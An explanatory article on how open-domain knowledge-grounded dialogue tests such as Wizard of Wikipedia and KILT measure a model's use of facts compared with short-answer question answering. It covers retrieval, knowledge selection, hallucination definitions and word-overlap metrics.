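# Open-domain dialogue as a test of how models use factual knowledge, compared with short-answer question answering

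## What do the two kinds of test ask of a model?

Short-answer question answering and knowledge-grounded dialogue both test how a language model, a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text, handles facts. In short-answer question answering, each question stands alone, and the right answer is a name, date, number or short phrase. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of such tests, gives the example "What is the capital of California?" In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the model converses with a person, and its replies should be based on identifiable sources, such as sentences from Wikipedia. Either test can be open-domain, meaning it is not limited to one subject or to a text supplied with the question.

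The two kinds of test look much alike in format. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) puts eleven datasets into one common format, in which a question-answering item takes a question as input and an answer as output, while a dialogue item takes the conversation so far as input and the next message as output. Each message by one speaker is a turn, and the turns before the one the model must write are the dialogue history.

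Both kinds of test can use the meaning of the word "armadillo". The short-answer question is "What does 'armadillo' mean in Spanish?", and the answer is "little armored one". The same fact appears in a chat from Wizard of Wikipedia (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of conversations in which one of two people could read Wikipedia passages while talking. The person without the passages said they had probably never seen an armadillo in real life. The other replied that they had seen some at the zoo and added, without being asked, that the name means "little armored one" in Spanish. The first speaker then asked whether "they" were native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world, and the other answered yes, mostly North, Central and South America.

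### What the conversation adds

Both of those speakers were human. A dialogue test replaces the knowledgeable one with a model, which must then do four things that a stand-alone question does not require.

In open-domain dialogue, a model has to work out what the user means from earlier turns. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968, and then asks how old he was when it was released. The reply "he was 25 years old" can't be checked by itself. Its full meaning, which Rashkin and colleagues call its explicature, is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete, because it leaves out when. A model that searches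 for facts has to fill in the same details before it searches, because "how old was he when it was released?" names neither the person nor the album.

The model must also decide which fact is relevant, and there may be no question to guide it. *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who writes only "Going to Kusakabe tonight", Kusakabe being a restaurant. A conversational model of the time wished the user a great time, while a person recommended a dish. The model's reply would pass a check for false statements, but it contains no knowledge. Messages that don't ask a question are common in chat. In the conversations Dinan and colleagues analysed, the speakers without access to Wikipedia asked a question in 13.9% of their utterances, and in 49.3% they neither asked nor answered one. When a system has found several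 sentences that might be useful, researchers call the choice among them knowledge selection.

The model then has to put the fact into a reply that fits the conversation. Dinan and colleagues told their knowledgeable speakers not to parrot Wikipedia, and to make what they shared fun and engaging where they could. In the armadillo chat, the zoo remark helps the reply fit by answering the other person's "I've never seen one" and leading into the fact about the name. Many other replies would have worked as well, such as one about the animal's diet or a question in return. The stand-alone question has one right answer, so it is far easier to mark.

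Finally, the model has to stay accurate and consistent over later turns. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) lists this requirement among the reasons dialogue is harder than question answering. Suppose the model in the Harrison exchange had dated the album to November 1970. Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, so the answer consistent with that date would be 27, but the correct answer would still be 25. The model could be both right and coherent only by taking back the earlier date. A stand-alone question never creates this conflict, because the model's earlier answers are not part of its input.

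### Answering from memory and answering after a search

Either kind of test can allow a model to look things up or forbid it. In a closed-book test, the model receives only the question or the dialogue history, so any other facts it uses must already be stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compare this to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand. In an open-book test, the model may search a collection of texts. Reading comprehension, in which the model is given the page that contains the answer, is the easiest format.

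Searching a collection and giving the model the results before it replies is called retrieval. Shuster and colleagues describe a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, which works in these steps:

1. A neural network converts every passage in the collection into a list of numbers, once and in advance.
2. Another network converts the question into a list of the same length.
3. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A higher sum means a closer match.
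4. It keeps the best-matching passages, attaches each one to the question, and gives the results to the model that writes the answer.

One version of the design combines the passages by weighting them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum is over the passages the system kept. If two passages have weights 0.8 and 0.2, and an answer has probability 0.5 given the first and 0.1 given the second, its overall probability is 0.42. In dialogue, the conversation history replaces the question. This makes the search harder because the input is longer and the system needs enough material to sustain a conversation, while a question needs only one fact.

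Ghazvininejad and colleagues wanted conversational models to use retrieval because collections of chat, however large, do not contain discussions of every entry in Wikipedia or every restaurant in a city. A model trained only on chat therefore tends to give evasive replies about anything people seldom discuss.

A closed-book score reflects what the model retained from training, while a score with retrieval also depends on the search engine and on how well the model reads the results. Anyone comparing a dialogue result with a short-answer result should therefore check that the model had the same access to sources in both. A model that could search during the dialogue but not during the short-answer test may do better in the dialogue only because it could search.

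### True, and faithful to a source

When a reply has a source, it can be right in two ways. It is true if it agrees with the facts, and faithful if the source supports it. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of news articles. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article did not mention the year. Maynez and colleagues counted the date as a hallucination, because their definition covers anything in a summary that the document does not support. They call a true addition like this a factual hallucination. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage says that water has a smell, so the statement that water is odorless is a hallucination even though it is true, while a model that repeated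 the passage's error would be faithful.

Rashkin and colleagues propose a test that judges only whether a source supports a reply. The evaluator puts "According to" and the source in front of the reply's full meaning, then asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting statement. The researchers leave the reliability of the source to a separate check.

The armadillo chat shows that it can be hard to judge whether a source supports a reply. One sentence in the knowledgeable speaker's passages said that the nine-banded armadillo, a single species, lives in North, Central and South America. The speaker's reply gave that range for armadillos in general. This is true, and another sentence the speaker could see supports it by describing armadillos as New World mammals. But a strict reader who had only the sentence on the nine-banded species could fairly mark the reply as unsupported.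 None of the passages supports the visit to the zoo.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the test. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify what it treats as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

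Short-answer tests use a list of accepted answers to judge whether a reply is true, while dialogue tests built on Wikipedia often judge whether it agrees with the source text. A claim that a model "hallucinates less" in one format than in the other may therefore mix two definitions of hallucination. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standards apart by using separate tests for answers from memory, answers with a search tool, and whether long replies stick to a document given to the model.

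### The case for short answers

Short answers are easy to mark, and anyone who repeats the marking gets the same result. The usual method is exact match. Roberts and colleagues describe converting the model's answer and the accepted answer to lower case, removing articles, punctuation and surplus spaces, and checking whether the two are identical. No human judge has to read the answers, so a test can include thousands of questions, which makes the score more precise. For a model that gets half of 4,000 independent questions right, the standard error of the score is about 0.8 percentage points.

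Two collections of questions appear repeatedly in the research on dialogue. Natural Questions consists of 323,045 real queries that people typed into Google, and its open-domain version keeps only those with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). TriviaQA consists of 95,956 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts.

A short answer also isolates what is being tested. If a model cannot give the Spanish meaning of "armadillo", it probably lacks the fact or failed to find it, whereas a poor turn in a chat could come from failing any of the four demands. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) chose short questions for much the same reason when they introduced the SimpleQA benchmark in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Long replies can contain dozens of factual claims, and checking an arbitrary claim is difficult. They had their question writers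 ask "which city" or "which company" where "where" alone would allow several answers.

However, the marking is only as good as the list of accepted answers. Roberts and colleagues read through 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic procedure had marked wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently from the accepted answers. Another 20 were correct but missing from the list. For example, the only accepted answer to where the United States launches space shuttles from was "florida", so a model that named the launch site got no credit. Another 17 were answers to questions that have no definite answer unless you know the date or article they refer to. The armadillo question has the same weakness. Wikipedia's sentence has "armoured" and the human speaker wrote "armored", so exact match would mark one of them wrong unless the list has both spellings.

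Better questions and longer lists of accepted answers can fix most of these problems, but they can't show whether a model that is accurate on short questions will also be accurate in long replies full of facts. Wei and colleagues say this remains an open question.

### The case for conversation

The usual argument for testing models in conversation is that people use them that way. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages are now requests for information. People use ChatGPT to discuss a wide range of subjects. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of volunteers in the United States between July 2025 and June 2026, and the largest of its 28 subjects, health and medicine, accounts for only one conversation in ten.

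Real users also rely on what they have already written. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined conversations with at least two user messages, using keyword rules to pick out details such as a budget, a place or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of 670 commercial conversations and 44.8% of 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection, the last message left out at least one kind of detail given earlier. Tannenbaum works for a company in AI search, and most of these details are constraints on a request, such as a price limit. Still, a test made of isolated questions leaves out this kind of context.

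It is less clear how closely open-domain dialogue tests resemble real chatbot use. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public logs of chatbot use, consist of a single message and its reply. Conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chats that users shared publicly, average 4.62 exchanges, though people may well share their longer and more interesting chats. When users do continue, they often want something new. In the multi-turn part of WildChat, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classes 40.4% of all user messages as new requests made after the opening one. These make up more than half of the follow-ups, and some concern an unrelated subject. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found that most conversations focus on everyday tasks, which differ from a friendly talk about a subject such as armadillos.

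The other argument for conversation, which does not depend on usage figures, is that in a chat the model has to choose which facts are worth discussing. Someone who asks "What does 'armadillo' mean in Spanish?" has already made that choice. The model's choice matters most to users who do not know what to ask, like the diner on the way to Kusakabe, who cannot ask about a dish they have never heard of. Two models could score the same on a quiz about that restaurant's menu, and only one of them might mention the dish to the diner.

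## How is a test of knowledge in conversation built?

Many later tests of knowledge in conversation copied or tried to correct the design of Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset that contains the armadillo chat. Dinan and colleagues built it because earlier collections of chat did not record which facts a speaker relied on. Ghazvininejad and colleagues, for example, collected about a million exchanges from Twitter in which the first message named a business. To each exchange they attached ten customer tips about that business from Foursquare, a site for reviewing local places, choosing the tips whose wording was closest to the message. But the people on Twitter had not written their replies from those tips. A reply could agree with a tip, contradict it or have nothing to do with it, so nobody could tell when the facts had been useful. Dinan and colleagues instead showed people facts on a screen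 while they conversed and had them click on the one they were using.

### The wizard and the apprentice

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, held the conversations in pairs. One played the "wizard", a knowledgeable speaker, and the other the "apprentice", a curious learner. The apprentice saw only the conversation and had instructions to go into depth about the topic while keeping the chat fun. The wizard also saw passages from Wikipedia, which changed as the conversation went on. A conversation ran like this:

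1. One of the two chose a topic from two or three suggestions and spoke first.
2. Whenever the apprentice sent a message, a search program found Wikipedia passages that might be relevant and showed them to the wizard.
3. The wizard opened any articles that looked promising and clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the reply they had in mind. If nothing suited, they clicked "no sentence used".
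4. The wizard wrote the reply.
5. The two carried on until one of them ended the chat, after at least four or five turns each.

The search program compared word counts, giving more weight to rare words. It returned the first paragraph of each of the seven articles that best matched the latest messages, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. On average, the wizard had about 61 sentences to choose from.

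One apprentice was a lifeguard and had explained that the job was to keep people from drowning. The wizard could see a sentence saying that in some areas the lifeguard service also carries out mountain rescues or provides the main emergency medical care. The wizard left out the part about medical care, mentioned having heard of lifeguards helping with mountain rescues, and asked whether that was part of the apprentice's job too. Wizards were told not to parrot Wikipedia because pasting in the whole sentence would have been just as accurate but would have given the apprentice little to answer.

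Wizards clicked "no sentence used" in only 6.2% of their turns. For nearly every other reply, the dataset records the conversation so far, the sentences the wizard could choose from, the one they picked and the reply they wrote. Researchers call the picked sentence the gold sentence and treat it as the right choice.

Dinan and colleagues planned to replace the human wizard with a model afterwards. They compare this to Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. They use the recorded conversations to train and test the model.

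Little of the talk resembles question answering. Apprentices asked a question in 13.9% of their messages, counting any message with a question mark or an opening such as "how" or "why". In 39.5% they were answering a question from the wizard, so the wizards asked more questions.

### Topics, seen and unseen

The dataset has 22,311 conversations and 201,999 messages, or about nine messages per conversation. It covers 1,365 topics, including commuting, Gouda cheese, podcasts and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The topics are things that people mention when they describe themselves, because they came from an older dataset in which crowdworkers had invented short descriptions of typical people. Annotators matched each sentence of a description to a Wikipedia page where they could. For example, they matched "Ariel is my favorite princess" to the page on *The Little Mermaid*, but found no page for "I am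 witty".

Dinan and colleagues split the test conversations in two:

| Part of the dataset | Conversations | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 18,430 | 1,247 |
| Validation (for tuning the models) | 1,948 | 599 |
| Test, seen topics | 965 | 533 |
| Test, unseen topics | 968 | 58 |

On a seen topic, a model can rely on what people said about the same subject in the training conversations. On an unseen topic, it has to use the Wikipedia passages or whatever else it has learned, so the unseen half is the better test of whether a model can use a source. However, the unseen half has only 58 topics, with about 17 conversations on each, so a few unusually easy or hard subjects could change the result.

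### One turn by a model

A model in the wizard's place works in three steps: it retrieves, selects and writes.

To retrieve text, the system uses the same search program as the human wizards. It searches separately for the topic, the wizard's last message and the apprentice's last message, because this worked better than one combined query. It then splits the results into sentences and puts the article's title in front of each. Without the title, a sentence such as "It is usually made from dairy products" would not show that the subject is ice cream.

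A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, scores each sentence against the dialogue history and selects the one with the highest score. The score is a dot product, which retrieval-augmented generation also uses to match passages to a question.

In the writing step, the system combines the selected sentence with the dialogue history, and the network generates a reply from them word by word. The network receives none of the other sentences, so it can't make up for a bad selection.

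Dinan and colleagues built two versions. In the two-stage version, they trained one network to select and a separate one to write. They also hid the selected sentence from the writer in part of its training, so that it would cope better with a poor selection. In the end-to-end version, a single network learns both jobs at once by reducing a combined error:

total error = (1 − λ) × writing error + λ × selection error

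The writing error falls as the network gives a higher probability to the human wizard's reply, and the selection error falls as it gives a higher probability to the sentence the wizard clicked. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the network learns to select only indirectly, from whether a sentence helped it predict the reply. On seen topics, a network trained that way picked the wizard's sentence 13.4% of the time, compared with 21.1% for one trained with the selection error.

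Some of the tested models choose the most fitting reply from the messages in the training conversations instead of writing their own, so they can only repeat what a crowdworker wrote.

### Is a different choice a mistake?

The usual measure of knowledge selection is the percentage of turns in which the model picks the sentence the wizard clicked. Dinan and colleagues' best result was 25.5% on seen topics, compared with 2.7% for a random pick, and 23.7% on unseen topics. An older type of network reached 23.0% on seen topics but only 8.9% on unseen ones, which suggests it had mostly learned what people tend to say about particular subjects.

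A model that picks the same sentence as the wizard only one time in four is still more accurate than people were at guessing the wizard's choice. In *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020) showed annotators 20 of the conversations and asked them to pick the sentence the wizard had most likely used. They were right 17.1% of the time, and 83.7% of the time when they could also see the wizard's reply. The sample is small, but the difference is very large, and it suggests that people had trouble because the conversation so far does not settle which sentence should come next. Kim and colleagues argue that unless the other person has asked a direct question, a speaker can continue with almost any of the available facts.

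For *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022) took one turn from each of 798 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Ten annotators marked every sentence, out of about 30 per turn, that the next reply could reasonably use. A sentence counted as relevant if at least six annotators marked it. On average, eight sentences per turn passed, and only 5% of the turns had exactly one. The average depends heavily on the cut-off, which Eric and colleagues set so that about a quarter of all the sentences would pass.

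The check on the gold sentences is harder to dismiss. The gold sentence, the wizard's own, was among the candidates in 697 of the conversations. It failed to reach the cut-off in 160 of those, and in 136 of the 160 some other sentence did reach it. In one such case the apprentice had said, "I've had my heart broken a few times, how about you?" The gold sentence came from the plot of a television episode set on the day before Valentine's Day. The annotators preferred sentences about heartbreak itself, such as one saying that the idea is at least 3,000 years old.

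These figures make the 25% look better. If eight sentences were suitable and a model always picked one of them at random, it would match the wizard at most 12.5% of the time. A model can therefore choose sensibly every time and still score half as much as the best model of 2018. To score higher, it has to learn which sentences wizards tend to choose as well as which are relevant.

The wizard's choice does not always lead to the best reply either. Eric and colleagues had a language model write two replies in each of 100 of the conversations, one from the gold sentence and one from the sentence with the most votes. Two expert annotators rated how informative the replies were from 0 to 2. On unseen topics, the average was 1.00 with the gold sentence and 1.25 with the most-voted sentence. On seen topics, it was 1.18 and 1.29. In one conversation, the user had just said that kale is a kind of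 cabbage. The model used the gold sentence to write that kale "is actually a leaf cabbage", and the most-voted sentence to write that colonists brought kale to North America in the 16th century.

Some choices are still plainly wrong, such as a sentence on another subject or one that doesn't answer a direct question. The score counts both these and the sensible alternatives as misses, so it can't show how many of a model's misses are real mistakes.

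Sun, Ren and Ren (2023), in *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues*, gave a model all the sentences of the most promising passage at once, each with a number, and trained it to output the number of the right one. It reached 34.2% accuracy on seen topics and 36.6% on unseen ones, the highest figures at the time. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences, accuracy on seen topics fell to 31.8%. They attribute such effects to neighbouring sentences clarifying one another. Another possible reason is that wizards tended to click on sentences in certain positions, a habit that would be useful for a model to learn only to raise its score.

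### What later datasets kept and changed

The successors mostly kept the idea of tying each reply to a source, but relaxed the rules on how speakers find and use it. Wizard of the Internet, collected at the same laboratory and described in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), replaces the automatic search with a search box. The wizard types the queries, can reword them, and may select several sentences or ignore the results. In 9,633 conversations, wizards searched in about 85% of their turns, and in the validation set Wikipedia accounted for under 9% of queries. The subject comes from the apprentice's interests, because Komeili and colleagues expected real users to talk to a chatbot about their own interests and not the chatbot's.

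*Topical-Chat* (2023) drops the fixed roles. Both people get reading material, which may be the same or different, so either can know more at any point. This is closer to how friends talk, but makes it less clear which speaker a model should replace. *Wizard of Search Engine* (2021) keeps the wizard and the seen and unseen halves of the test for conversations in which someone is looking for information.

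A more radical approach uses no human speakers. For *TalkFa* (2026), a collection of dialogues in Farsi, GPT-4o wrote about 4,200 six-turn chats from Wikipedia paragraphs and gave a reference for every turn. Two native speakers then read and revised all of them, checking that each turn kept to its paragraph. This is cheaper than pairing up crowdworkers and ties replies more closely to their sources. But because one model wrote both sides, the chats don't show how real people change the subject, misunderstand or lose interest.

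### Finding a fact and using it

When a model with access to Wikipedia gives a poor reply, it may have found the wrong fact or used the right one badly. To separate these two errors, Dinan and colleagues ran each model twice, once with the sentence it had selected (the "predicted" knowledge) and once with the gold sentence. They scored the replies by unigram F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the human wizard's on a scale of 0 to 100.

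| Model | Seen topics, own choice | Seen topics, gold sentence | Unseen topics, own choice | Unseen topics, gold sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 16.9 | 35.5 | 14.4 | 32.2 |
| Two-stage | 18.9 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
| No access to Wikipedia | 17.8 | – | 14.0 | – |
| Repeating the last message | 13.8 | – | 13.7 | – |

When given the gold sentence, the end-to-end model more than doubled its score on seen topics and overtook the two-stage model, which had scored higher when each model chose its own sentence. The end-to-end model was therefore better at writing from a given sentence but worse at choosing one. Dinan and colleagues' separately trained selector also matched the wizard's choice more often than the end-to-end model did.

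The bottom rows show that a system can score well above zero without using Wikipedia. A program that repeats the apprentice's last message scores 13.8. On seen topics, the end-to-end model that chose its own sentence scored only three points higher than that program, and it scored lower than the model with no access to Wikipedia.

The gap between 16.9 and 35.5 only partly reflects bad choices, because a model can also lose points for choosing a good sentence that differs from the human wizard's. The wizard wrote the reply from the gold sentence, so a model that receives that sentence also receives many of the words it will be scored on. In the lifeguard chat, such a model would probably mention mountain rescues, as the wizard did. The wizard could also see a sentence about lifeguards' first-aid training. A model that chose that one could have written an equally good reply that shared hardly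 any words with the wizard's.

Li and Ouyang (2024), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added a run in which the model received all the candidate sentences. On 100 of the seen-topic test conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 20.0 with no sentences, 25.1 with all of them and 27.6 with only the gold one. On HotpotQA, a short-answer dataset whose questions require facts from more than one place in Wikipedia, the corresponding scores were 43.7, 78.0 and 82.8.

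In both tests, most of the benefit came from having the right sentence somewhere in the input, and removing the others added only a little. Li and Ouyang conclude that a strong model hardly needs a separate selection step, and suspect that earlier studies found one useful because their models were weaker. Selection accuracy therefore matters less than it did in 2018. The total gain was only 7.6 points in dialogue, compared with 39.1 in the other test. Li and Ouyang point out that a conversation allows many plausible replies, and that the sentences a wizard passed over may be relevant too.

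GPT-4o-mini, though much more capable, also scored lower with the gold sentence than the end-to-end model of 2018, 27.6 compared with 35.5. The two figures come from different samples, so they can't be compared exactly. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the older model had learned to write like a crowdworker, since Dinan and colleagues had trained it on thousands of wizards' replies, while GPT-4o-mini got only a prompt.

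### Which partner did people like?

Overlap with a recorded reply doesn't measure whether people would enjoy talking to the model, so Dinan and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with their models for three to five turns on a chosen topic. Each person then rated how much they liked the conversation from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers collected 100 conversations between two people, one of whom gave the rating. In all there were 546 conversations and 464 raters.

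To measure how much knowledge each speaker had shown, they also scored the word overlap between everything the speaker said and the first ten sentences of the Wikipedia article on the topic, again from 0 to 100.

| Conversation partner | Rating, seen topics | Wikipedia overlap, seen | Rating, unseen topics | Wikipedia overlap, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.13 | 11.1 | 4.34 | 10.6 |
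| Picks a stored reply, with Wikipedia | 3.43 | 23.4 | 3.14 | 16.3 |
| Picks a stored reply, without Wikipedia | 3.33 | 19.8 | 3.12 | 13.7 |
| Writes its own reply, with Wikipedia (two-stage) | 2.92 | 30.0 | 2.93 | 26.2 |
| Writes its own reply, without Wikipedia | 2.11 | 15.3 | 2.54 | 10.1 |

On seen topics, people had the lowest overlap with Wikipedia and the highest rating. The two-stage model had by far the highest overlap, nearly three times that of people, but its rating was 1.2 points lower.

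The ratings don't show that facts spoil a conversation, though. Access to Wikipedia raised the rating of models that write their own replies from 2.11 to 2.92 on seen topics, a statistically significant difference, and the overlap rose too. Access made no significant difference to the rating of models that pick a stored reply.

The human partners in this comparison were not wizards and had no Wikipedia panel. Dinan and colleagues noticed that they made more small talk and often used the topic only to start the conversation. The wizards in the dataset had an overlap of 43.3, higher than any model's, but nobody rated their conversations on this scale. We therefore don't know how much people would have liked a human partner who drew that much on Wikipedia, which would have been the better comparison for a model in the wizard's place.

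The ratings do rule out using the overlap as a substitute for asking people. Dinan and colleagues had themselves noted that a model could show knowledge by copying parts of Wikipedia without being engaging. Their reading of sample conversations suggests why the two-stage model lost points. It copied long fragments, fell back on formulas such as "I don't know, but I do know that" followed by an extract, and often gave information without inviting a reply. Asked whether it liked Chicago deep-dish pizza, it replied only that Chicago-style pizza may be deep-dish or stuffed.

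The model could also turn a true sentence into a false one. In a chat about Granny Smith apples, it said that people had grown them for thousands of years in Asia and Europe. That is true of apples in general, but the Granny Smith is a modern variety from Australia. A count of shared words can't detect this kind of mistake.

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) had new judges compare the models' conversations on unseen topics with human ones. Each judge read two conversations side by side and chose between the speakers. Judges chose the person over the two-stage model 73% of the time when asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length, but only 56% of the time when asked which was more knowledgeable. A single score would not have shown that the model seemed almost as knowledgeable as a person but was a much worse companion.

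Li and colleagues also warn against comparing numerical ratings between studies, because the first systems judges see influence their scores. The 4.13 and the 2.92 are therefore best compared with each other, since both come from one 2018 experiment with models far weaker than today's.

These conversations are still used to test newer models. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) does so with both GPT-4o and human raters as judges. The two agreed less on Wizard of Wikipedia than on the study's other dataset, probably because GPT-4o tends to give brief replies low marks for informativeness. Such a judge would take marks off for a remark like "I've seen them at the zoo".

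## Why did better retrieval raise question-answering scores but barely move dialogue scores?

KILT puts eleven datasets into one format, so researchers can test the same system on short-answer questions and conversations while it searches the same text for both. Petroni and colleagues took a single copy of Wikipedia, dated 1 August 2019 and containing 5.9 million articles, and looked in it for the passages that each dataset gives as evidence. They dropped test and validation items whose passages had changed too much, about 18% on average, so every remaining item has its evidence somewhere in that copy.

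The comparison covered three kinds of system on the question-answering and dialogue datasets. BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, responded without searching for information. BART + DPR added the Dense Passage Retriever, a neural search program that found passages for BART to use in its responses. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, combined the same two parts but trained them together, so the search could learn to find passages that led to better responses.

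| | Natural Questions (exact match) | TriviaQA (exact match) | Wizard of Wikipedia (unigram F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, from memory | 21.75 | 32.39 | 12.86 |
| BART + DPR | 41.27 | 58.55 | 15.19 |
| RAG | 44.39 | 71.27 | 13.11 |
| How often RAG ranked the right page first | 59.49% | 48.68% | 57.78% |

From BART to RAG, the score doubled on Natural Questions and more than doubled on TriviaQA, while the dialogue score rose by a quarter of a point.

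Poor retrieval can't explain the small gain in dialogue scores, because RAG ranked the right Wikipedia page first about as often for conversations as for Natural Questions. BART + DPR got the highest dialogue score of the three systems, although DPR alone ranked the right page first in only 25.48% of conversations, less than half RAG's rate.

Two explanations remain. Conversations may require few facts that the model doesn't already have, which would make dialogue a poor test of knowledge. Or retrieval may have made the replies more accurate in ways that unigram F1 doesn't measure, in which case dialogue is a sound test but needs a better metric.

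### Credit only with the right page

Petroni and colleagues also published a stricter version of each score because they wanted systems to back up their output with evidence. A system gets its usual points for an item only if it ranked a complete set of evidence pages at the top, which for these three datasets means one page. Under this rule, RAG's score falls from 44.39 to 32.69 on Natural Questions, from 71.27 to 38.13 on TriviaQA and from 13.11 to 8.75 on Wizard of Wikipedia.

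Together, the two versions show how much the right page was worth:

average score with the right page = strict score ÷ share of items with the right page

average score without it = (usual score − strict score) ÷ share of items without it

For Natural Questions, the first line gives 32.69 ÷ 0.5949, or about 55, and the second gives 11.70 ÷ 0.4051, or about 29. The same calculations give 78 and 65 for TriviaQA, and 15.1 and 10.3 for Wizard of Wikipedia.

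RAG could answer most trivia questions without the page listed as evidence, probably because many pages repeat the same well-known facts. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may be incomplete. In dialogue, replies written with the right page scored about 50% higher on unigram F1 than the others, so the metric is at least somewhat sensitive to retrieval. But some of that difference may arise because an obvious next subject makes it easier both to find the right page and to write the reply.

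The quarter-point gain is not very reliable. In *Hindsight*, Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021) urge caution about the early KILT scores for Wizard of Wikipedia, because a bug in the data preparation script had led Petroni and colleagues to replace the training and validation sets. On the corrected data, a system trained in the same way as RAG scored 18.11, up from 13.11. It also used a different search model, so the correction accounts for only part of the rise.

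An experiment by Shuster and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing BART with and without retrieval on the original Wizard of Wikipedia data. With retrieval, unigram F1 rose from 20.9 to 22.4 on seen topics and from 18.7 to 21.7 on unseen topics. These gains of 1.5 and 3 points are much smaller than the doubling on Natural Questions.

### How word overlap marks a reply

Exact match, the score for short answers, is either 1 or 0. Unigram F1, the score for dialogue replies, starts from the same clean-up of the texts, which removes articles and punctuation. The program then counts the words that the model's reply shares with the human wizard's:

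precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the human's reply

unigram F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls if the model pads its reply, and recall falls if it leaves out words the human used. Word order makes no difference.

Suppose the human wrote "He is a retired French footballer" about Thierry Henry. The scoring ignores articles, so this reply has five words. A model that replies "He is a retired English footballer" matches four of them. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80, although the reply is false. Another model replies "Yes, he won the 1998 World Cup with France." This is true, but only one of its eight words, "he", appears in the human's reply. Precision is 1/8, recall is 1/5, and F1 is 0.15.

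In a short-answer test, a model asked which country Henry played for would get 1 for "France" and 0 for "England". In the dialogue example, the same mistake loses only a fifth of the mark.

The formula shows the same weakness with real replies. Shuster and colleagues print a conversation in which the apprentice calls Henry an all-time favourite. The human wizard replies, "He was good. he is a retired French professional footballer". BART, answering from memory, calls Henry a great player who was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval says that he was born in 1977 and is a French coach and former player. The formula gives BART's reply 0.32 and the retrieval version's reply 0.37. BART's false reply gets its entire score from the words it shares with the wizard's, which are "was", "is" and two uses of "he".

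Paranjape and colleagues found that common words, together with words already in the conversation, could account for up to 80% of unigram F1. A model gets most of those words right whether or not it knows the subject.

The study also suggests that dialogue scores are low because a conversation allows many good replies, not only because scoring relies on word overlap. The researchers trained the same kind of system on a version of MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, in which the answers are full sentences with a median length of 11 words. It scored about 60 there, compared with 18 on Wizard of Wikipedia.

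The search model is also harder to train when a conversation has many possible good replies. During RAG's training, a passage gets credit when it helps the model predict the recorded reply. If five passages would all suit the conversation and the wizard used one of them, the other four count as failures. Paranjape and colleagues added a second search model, used only in training, which sees the human's reply as well as the conversation and so can find the passage behind it. The ordinary search model learns from this second model. In the validation conversations, the gold passage appeared among the top ten results 63.9% of the time, up from 52.8%, but unigram F1 on the KILT test rose only from 18.11 to 19.19.

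### Comparing the reply with its source

Shuster and colleagues proposed two other scores. Knowledge F1 uses the same formula as unigram F1 but compares the model's reply with the gold sentence, the one the wizard clicked on, rather than the wizard's reply. It is meant to measure whether the model used the relevant fact, whatever its conversational style. Rare F1 compares the model's reply with the human's but counts only infrequent words, defined as those in the lower half of the cumulative frequency distribution of words in the human messages.

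This is how the scores compare in the validation conversations on seen topics:

| Reply | Unigram F1 | Knowledge F1 | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's own reply | 100 | 35.9 | 100 |
| The gold sentence, repeated word for word | 35.9 | 100 | 39.5 |
| BART, from memory | 21.0 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| BART with retrieval, five passages | 22.5 | 26.0 | 17.8 |
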